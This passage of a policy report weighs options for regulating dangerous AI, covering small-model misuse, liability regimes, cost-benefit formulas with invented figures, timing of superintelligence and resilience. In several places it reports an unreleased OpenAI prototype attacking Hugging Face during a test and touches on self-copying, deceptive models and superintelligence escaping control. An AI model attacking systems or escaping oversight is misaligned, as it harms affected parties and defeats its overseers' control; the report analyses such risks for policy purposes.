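The case for regulating a few companies depends on the assumption that only they can build dangerous models. Caputo (2025) explains that large-scale training made this assumption reasonable, because regulators could track computing resources to find the important developers and roughly predict a new model's abilities. Caputo sees growing evidence that the period when this was true is ending.

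Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, a study from the research organisation RAND, investigated how much harm people could do with small models and ordinary hardware. The work had three parts:

1. Puri collected test results for more than 5,000 open models from Hugging Face and averaged each model's scores on six tests. The size of model needed to reach an average of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year.
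2. Puri took real cases of disinformation and fraud, including automated posts about Brexit, and broke each into tasks such as writing messages, making images and cloning voices. Puri then measured the computing power that AI models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would need for these tasks, and varied assumptions such as the length of a post.
3. Puri made similar measurements for legitimate work, including predicting the structure of proteins and transcribing calls to customer service centres.

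Nearly all the harmful campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre chip, would be enough for even the highest estimates, and cost only thousands of dollars on eBay. Every legitimate workload needed more computing power than any harmful campaign, so a limit low enough to prevent the fraud would also block legitimate work such as biology research.

The study measured whether criminals could produce the material, which is easier than getting people to believe it. Puri accepts that models this small may not yet be good enough for every campaign, and that developers may have tuned some models to score well on tests. The study covered no mass-casualty attacks, so it is weak evidence about biological weapons. It does provide good evidence that rules on frontier developers will miss much AI-assisted fraud, and the fall in model size gives reason to expect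 more dangerous abilities to spread too.

If that happened, governments would have few good options. Ball and Ramakrishnan think strict limits on using and possessing powerful models might then seem necessary, but warn that these would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Punishing users only after they cause harm would protect privacy better, but anonymous attackers are hard to find. Curl and Rozenshtein also worry that unclear penalties would scare journalists, artists and small businesses away from legitimate uses.

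They recommend strengthening society's defences where possible, for example by using AI to fix software flaws or by improving ventilation to slow the spread of disease. These defences help against any attacker, whatever model the attacker has, and most don't require anyone to watch users. However, some would take years to build, and some attacks may have no good defence. Rules on large developers would be useful in the meantime, because the newest abilities would probably appear in their models first and give defenders some warning.

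### A product-safety ban or a criminal one

A government could ban the most dangerous AI with either a product-safety law or a criminal law. Product-safety law controls what companies sell, mainly through fines and recalls, and sometimes by requiring approval before sale. Criminal law punishes conduct, often with prison.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that governments will choose the product-safety model because the EU already has. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The EU's AI Act bans selling or using AI systems for practices such as social scoring, but companies may still develop them. The lawyer fears that companies would treat fines as a cost of doing business and avoid most of the ban, as multinationals legally avoid most of their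 taxes.

AI systems can cause harm during development. OpenAI's prototype, which never went on sale, attacked Hugging Face. But product-safety law can apply before a sale, as drug approval shows, and its fines can be large. The EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned AI practice.

The lawyer wants a ban to forbid specific abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without human help, and to hold developers liable regardless of intent. The template for this precision is nuclear inspection, which defines a significant quantity as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. But inspectors can weigh plutonium, and there is no comparable way to measure a model's ability to deceive. A ban based on abilities would also give companies an incentive to avoid testing for them, which Ball and Ramakrishnan warn about.

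*How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre's chapter in *Keep the Future Human*, relies on compute instead. Aguirre would start by capping the total compute behind an AI system's output at 10^27 operations, and would limit how fast the system runs to 10^20 operations a second. Checking compliance would involve only a handful of large companies, so he thinks it wouldn't require intrusive surveillance. He accepts that as hardware improves, the limits would apply to smaller clusters and perhaps to single chips.

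Aguirre would add strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. In some cases, people at the company would also face criminal charges. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

The threat of prison might deter an executive who would be willing to let shareholders pay a fine. But prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is difficult when experts disagree about what a model can do. Engineers who feared prosecution might also hide the near misses that regulators most need to hear about. And imprisoning people for accidents they had no reason to expect would break a basic norm of criminal justice.

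American export law offers a compromise. A company can face a civil fine for an unlicensed export even if it didn't mean to break the law, but a prison sentence requires a wilful violation. The FRONTIER Act treats emergency orders similarly, with daily fines for companies and prison only for people who wilfully disobey.

This combination would keep most of the advantages of regulating companies if it were applied to a few large developers. It would work less well against someone running a dangerous model on a home computer, who has no turnover to fine and no auditor to notice a violation. Prison would be almost the only serious penalty for that person.

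## How the options rank under different assumptions

Two people can agree about how well audits and treaties work and still want different laws, because one of them thinks an AI catastrophe is much more likely than the other does. A simple formula shows how far that one number can change the answer:

V = r·e·L − C − q·H

V is the net value of a measure. The first term is its safety benefit, where r is the chance of a catastrophe without the measure (over the next 20 years, say), e is the share of that chance the measure removes, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. C is the ordinary social cost. The last term represents the precedent effect, where q is the chance that the measure leads to serious abuse of power and H is the harm from that abuse.

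### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. L is 1,000 and H is 500, so serious abuse is half as bad as the catastrophe.

| Measure | e | C | q | V if r = 1% | V if r = 5% | V if r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 2% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Audits with stop orders | 10% | 1 | 0.2% | −1 | 3 | 18 |
| Treaty cap on compute | 50% | 20 | 2% | −25 | −5 | 70 |

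With these figures, the value of each measure depends only on r:

- Disclosure: V = 20r − 0.1
- Audits: V = 100r − 2
- Cap: V = 500r − 30

Disclosure is the best option when r is between 0.5% and about 2.4%, audits are best from there to 7%, and the cap is best above 7%. Disclosure and audits are equally good when 80r = 1.9, and audits and the cap are equally good when 400r = 28. If r is under 0.5%, even disclosure is worse than doing nothing.

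Expert opinion doesn't settle which range is right. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Under the invented figures used in this report, that difference would determine whether audits or a global cap ranked higher.

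The chance of abuse can also reverse the ranking. At r = 20%, the cap is worth 80 − 500q and audits are worth 18, so audits rank higher once q, the cap's chance of leading to serious abuse, passes about 12%. Someone who takes the danger very seriously can therefore consistently oppose the cap if they think that chance is more than one in eight.

David Johnston, who thinks strict compute controls could lead to something worse than extinction, would also object to the value of H. If H is 2,000 and q has its original values, the cap beats audits only when r is above about 14%.

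The ranking depends just as much on effectiveness. At r = 20%, the cap ranks below audits if it removes less than 24% of the risk instead of 50%, which could easily happen if a major power cheated.

### What the formula leaves out

Some values are hard to score. A person who believes that governments may never forbid scientists to publish their ideas won't change their mind because C rises from 20 to 25, since they regard free inquiry as a limit on what governments may do, whatever the total. The formula can include a large penalty for censorship, but the size chosen for that penalty largely determines whether the formula favors censorship.

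V is also a total, so it is the same whether the losses fall on five rich companies or a million patients. Delay hurts some people more than others. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want advanced AI early, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country loses less by waiting for a safer one. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as it should under many theories of justice, delay counts as a greater loss.

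Finally, the formula treats each measure separately. Audits make stop orders more useful, because officials learn what to stop. Disclosure and audits partly overlap, so adopting both would probably remove less than 12% of the risk. A measure can also increase the risk if it fails. Suppose the treaty has a one-in-five chance of collapsing, and the stored-up chips and methods would then raise the risk by half. The average value of e for the cap falls from 50% to 30%. At r = 10%, the cap's value drops from 20 to 0, while audits are still worth 8.

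### How much delay costs

The largest estimates of the cost of delay come from medicine. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that people could control might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing itself. Bostrom therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching immediately raises life expectancy if

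(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%. But the result depends on a cure for ageing, and if people could expect only 60 more years after a successful launch, the limit would fall to 33%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. Waiting to launch is often better when safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

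| Fall in risk per year of research | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it is 18% after one year. Waiting that year raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. But in the model, 2.5% of people die each year while they wait. The two effects almost cancel, which is why the best wait is so short.

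However, that 2.5% annual death rate is too high. It comes from treating 40 years of remaining life as a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year, although most people alive today are young enough to face little risk for decades. The 170,000 daily deaths add up to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. At 0.8%, the same model recommends waiting about 11 years instead of eight months. The right wait is probably somewhat shorter, because today's population will age, but the published table clearly understates the case for waiting.

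The results also depend on other assumptions. If the initial risk is 50% and research cuts it by 1% a year, the best policy is to launch immediately. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best policy is to wait 29 years. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and accepts that other considerations matter. Including future generations would favour longer delays, because they would lose far more from extinction than from a few years' wait.

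Bostrom also argues that in many scenarios the best plan is to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, because safety researchers will probably learn fastest once they can study the actual system. An early pause that seems pointless may also make people less willing to accept a later one. These are reasons to prefer stop orders to an immediate halt to data centres. But the plan depends on developers being able to contain a finished system while they study it, and OpenAI's prototype attacked Hugging Face during a test.

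### How much risk is faster growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk, δ, of killing everyone. If expected welfare is U₀ without the AI and U₁ with it if humanity survives, society should use the AI when (1 − δ)·U₁ is greater than U₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − U₀/U₁.

The ranking depends mostly on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer, which economists represent with a number called γ. When γ is close to 1, doubling a person's income adds about the same amount to their welfare however rich they already are. When γ is 2 or 3, no amount of income can raise welfare above a fixed ceiling.

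| γ | Highest acceptable risk: 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The higher values of γ are more plausible, because values of 1 or below imply that people should accept almost any chance of extinction for infinite income. At these higher values, wealth alone justifies very little risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they offset the risk of death directly. Most of the harm from delay would therefore come from cures arriving late, and a policy that restricted general-purpose models but exempted medical AI might avoid some of that harm. How much it avoided would depend on whether narrow medical systems could find the same cures.

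These risk limits are too high to guide decisions about temporary delays, because Jones compares using the AI with never using it and leaves out the option of making it safer first. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and the possibility of economic growth without advanced AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

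A newer model estimates the price of a specific delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and the development of stronger models. At full speed, it goes from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. One alternative works as follows:

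1. For 12 months the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research.
2. It then develops the same models on the same schedule, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so it needs only an eighth of it for development instead of half.
3. It spends the rest on more safety research until the final model is ready, and then serves customers again.

The chance of catastrophe falls to 8% even if safety research is about 30% less productive than in the model's main estimate. Customers get nothing for 30 months but lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, because AI services would be worth far more in the later years.

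This would be well worth it, but the 75% figure and the assumed productivity of safety research are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would only prolong people's exposure to existing models. Gan also treats competition only as a 12-month limit on delay, so we can't tell from the model whether a rival would use the year to take the lead.

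### How much should society pay for lower risk?

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per head. Jones uses this value to estimate how much the country should spend on reducing AI risk. The main case assumes that:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction at the end of a ten-year period
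- spending can remove at most half of that risk
- a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part
- the welfare of future generations counts for nothing

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

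These percentages look much too high for the paper's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The model seems to count the safety gained over ten years but only one year of lost consumption.

The same inputs give a more useful result without the model. Spending one year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would remove a quarter of the risk. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person if the risk is 1%, which doesn't justify the spending, and $250,000 if the risk is 10%, which easily does. Much cheaper measures could be justified even at 1% if they worked.

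Effectiveness is the weakest input in all of this work. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in a *Discussion* of the paper, noted the "huge uncertainty" about its parameters but praised it for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general, without appeal to the interests of people in the distant future. That matters politically because an argument based on the distant future can also require sacrifices that no democratic government could ask of its voters.

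### Radical optionality

If nobody knows r or e, governments could spend money on finding out and on being ready to act. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, call for almost unlimited public spending on this, but for little regulation yet. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
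2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the expertise for that oversight.

They want companies to report safety information to the government and outside auditors to check it. They would protect employees who report serious dangers even when no company has broken the law. Governments would hire many more AI experts, perhaps with a reserve corps for emergencies, and would help companies protect their models from foreign spies. An agency would define which models the rules cover, because it can update a definition faster than a legislature. Congress would not override state laws until it had decided what should replace them.

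Winter and Bullock say these measures would place a negligible burden on companies. Their best example is a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which they say would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They acknowledge that audits would cost more. They also think the strategy could appeal to people who want a treaty or a moratorium, since neither had a realistic chance of becoming law soon when they wrote in April 2026. The moratorium has since gained support in Congress, but its chances still look poor.

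With the invented figures from earlier, waiting can be worth more than acting now. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, and officials will learn the true value in two years. Adopting the cap now is worth 22.5 on average. Waiting and then choosing the best measure is worth about 35, because the world avoids a burdensome treaty if the danger turns out to be small.

But this assumes that the cap will still be possible in two years. If officials might lose that option and have to settle for audits, waiting is better only when the chance of losing it is below about 48%. Any risk of a catastrophe during the two years further weakens the case for waiting.

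The most serious problem with the strategy is that some options may expire while governments prepare, and officials may get no clear signal to act. Treaty supporters argue that the chance to restrain AI is already closing, and Scher and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities are hard to predict. More expertise would help officials recognize warning signs, but it can't guarantee that there will be any.

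Even with a clear warning, the government might act too slowly. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, and use this to argue against overriding state rules too early. The same figure is a reason to doubt that Congress could pass new restrictions in time. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect automatically when a stated condition is met, which would reduce the delay. However, the condition has to be written in advance, and they think governments are very bad at predicting technology.

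Emergency powers would be faster, but Winter and Bullock deliberately don't propose expanding them, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Their caution is reasonable, but it means that a well-informed government might see a disaster coming and have no lawful way to stop it. A narrow stop order with early court review would provide one, with some risk of abuse.

They also take seriously the opposite worry, that a government with more capacity to regulate will find more reasons to regulate. Their answer is oversight by elected politicians, which is weak protection when those politicians are abusing the power, as in the Anthropic dispute. But expert staff and incident reports are much harder to turn against a critic than the power to ban a product.

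### Resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to be a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, one that changes society profoundly but over decades. They would address catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, by improving society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. Like the supporters of optionality, they want governments to work on reducing uncertainty.

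Their case depends on a distinction between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people to use them. Invention can be very fast while the other two steps remain slow. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, and failures like this make hospitals cautious.

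If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will have time to notice problems and fix them, as it did when regulators added automatic pauses to stock trading after a sudden crash in 2010. Restrictions meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would then bring little benefit. They predict that such restrictions would make matters much worse, because the real problems would be familiar ones such as inequality. In the formula, r would be low and the cost of the cap would be high.

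Unlike any of the restrictive measures, resilience measures such as better software security work against any attacker, so they don't depend on identifying the dangerous developers in advance. They also set no precedent for closing a company.

The main objection to resilience is that it works best against harms that people survive. Societies usually build it by learning from failures, which they could not do after extinction. Defences such as better ventilation can also take years to build, while a dangerous model might spread in a week. It is hard to say what a resilient society would do if a superintelligence escaped human control.

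Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this scenario assumes a kind of superintelligence they consider incoherent and a sudden leap in abilities, which they reject. Slow adoption is only partly relevant here. It limits how much good or harm AI can do through hospitals and offices, but a hacker can use AI without waiting for those institutions to reorganize their work. They also believe that risks come mainly from deploying AI, so the speed of invention matters little. The Hugging Face hack is strong evidence against that belief, since the main attacker was an unreleased prototype.

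Much of their evidence on adoption is also old for such a fast-moving subject. Their figures for AI use at work, 0.5% to 3.5% of American working hours, date from August 2024. The history of electricity's adoption is less likely to go out of date, but electricity could not help develop its successor, as Amodei says AI has begun to do.

The disagreement is easier to resolve in practice than in theory because governments can both fund defences and audit developers. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology loses little if the audits prove unnecessary. The harder conflict is over the treaty cap, which would be a terrible policy if AI is a normal technology but may be necessary if it isn't.

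### Who has to prove their case?

Matthew Barnett, who warned that an AI pause could become indefinite, thinks people who want a moratorium bear a special burden of proof. Because societies don't pause most new technologies, he would support a moratorium only if its benefits clearly and significantly outweighed its costs. A critic replied that the benefits only need to be larger than the costs, once the estimate includes every kind of cost. Pauses may be rare because few technologies have been dangerous enough to need one.

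Barnett answered with an example about censorship. A leader wants to silence a professor whose views are worthless, and an adviser calculates that this would do slightly more good than harm. The leader still shouldn't do it, because such calculations easily miss effects like the fear that the censorship would cause among other professors. A general rule against censorship is more reliable than one official's calculation. Barnett thinks a presumption against banning technologies deserves similar respect.

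The critic replied that if an estimate leaves out some costs, they should be added. In the formula, they belong in q·H. A special burden of proof goes further. For example, if the extra benefits of a stricter measure had to be at least twice its extra costs, the risk needed to justify moving from audits to the cap would rise from 7% to 14% with the invented figures. Anyone who had already included the full cost of a bad precedent would then be counting it twice.

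The critic is right in principle, but Barnett's rule has some practical value. Nobody can estimate q or H well, and officials who want a power have an incentive to underestimate how they might abuse it. An extra margin therefore makes sense as protection when a measure is hard to reverse, but it makes little sense for a disclosure law, which legislators can repeal fairly easily if it proves useless.

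Some advocates of restriction want to reverse the burden of proof. The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might be dangerous until the people who want to do it have proved it safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because regulation can do harm too. They argue that excessive rules on nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution, because people burned other fuels instead. They prefer to presume that new technologies help, since most have in the long run. This record is reassuring about ordinary harms, but it could not include a technology that caused human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

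The argument for an extra margin also applies to developers. A company that publishes a dangerous model's weights can't take them back, and it profits from underestimating the risk just as an ambitious official gains from underestimating abuse. If irreversible steps and self-interested estimates justify a higher standard of proof for regulators, they seem to justify one for developers too.
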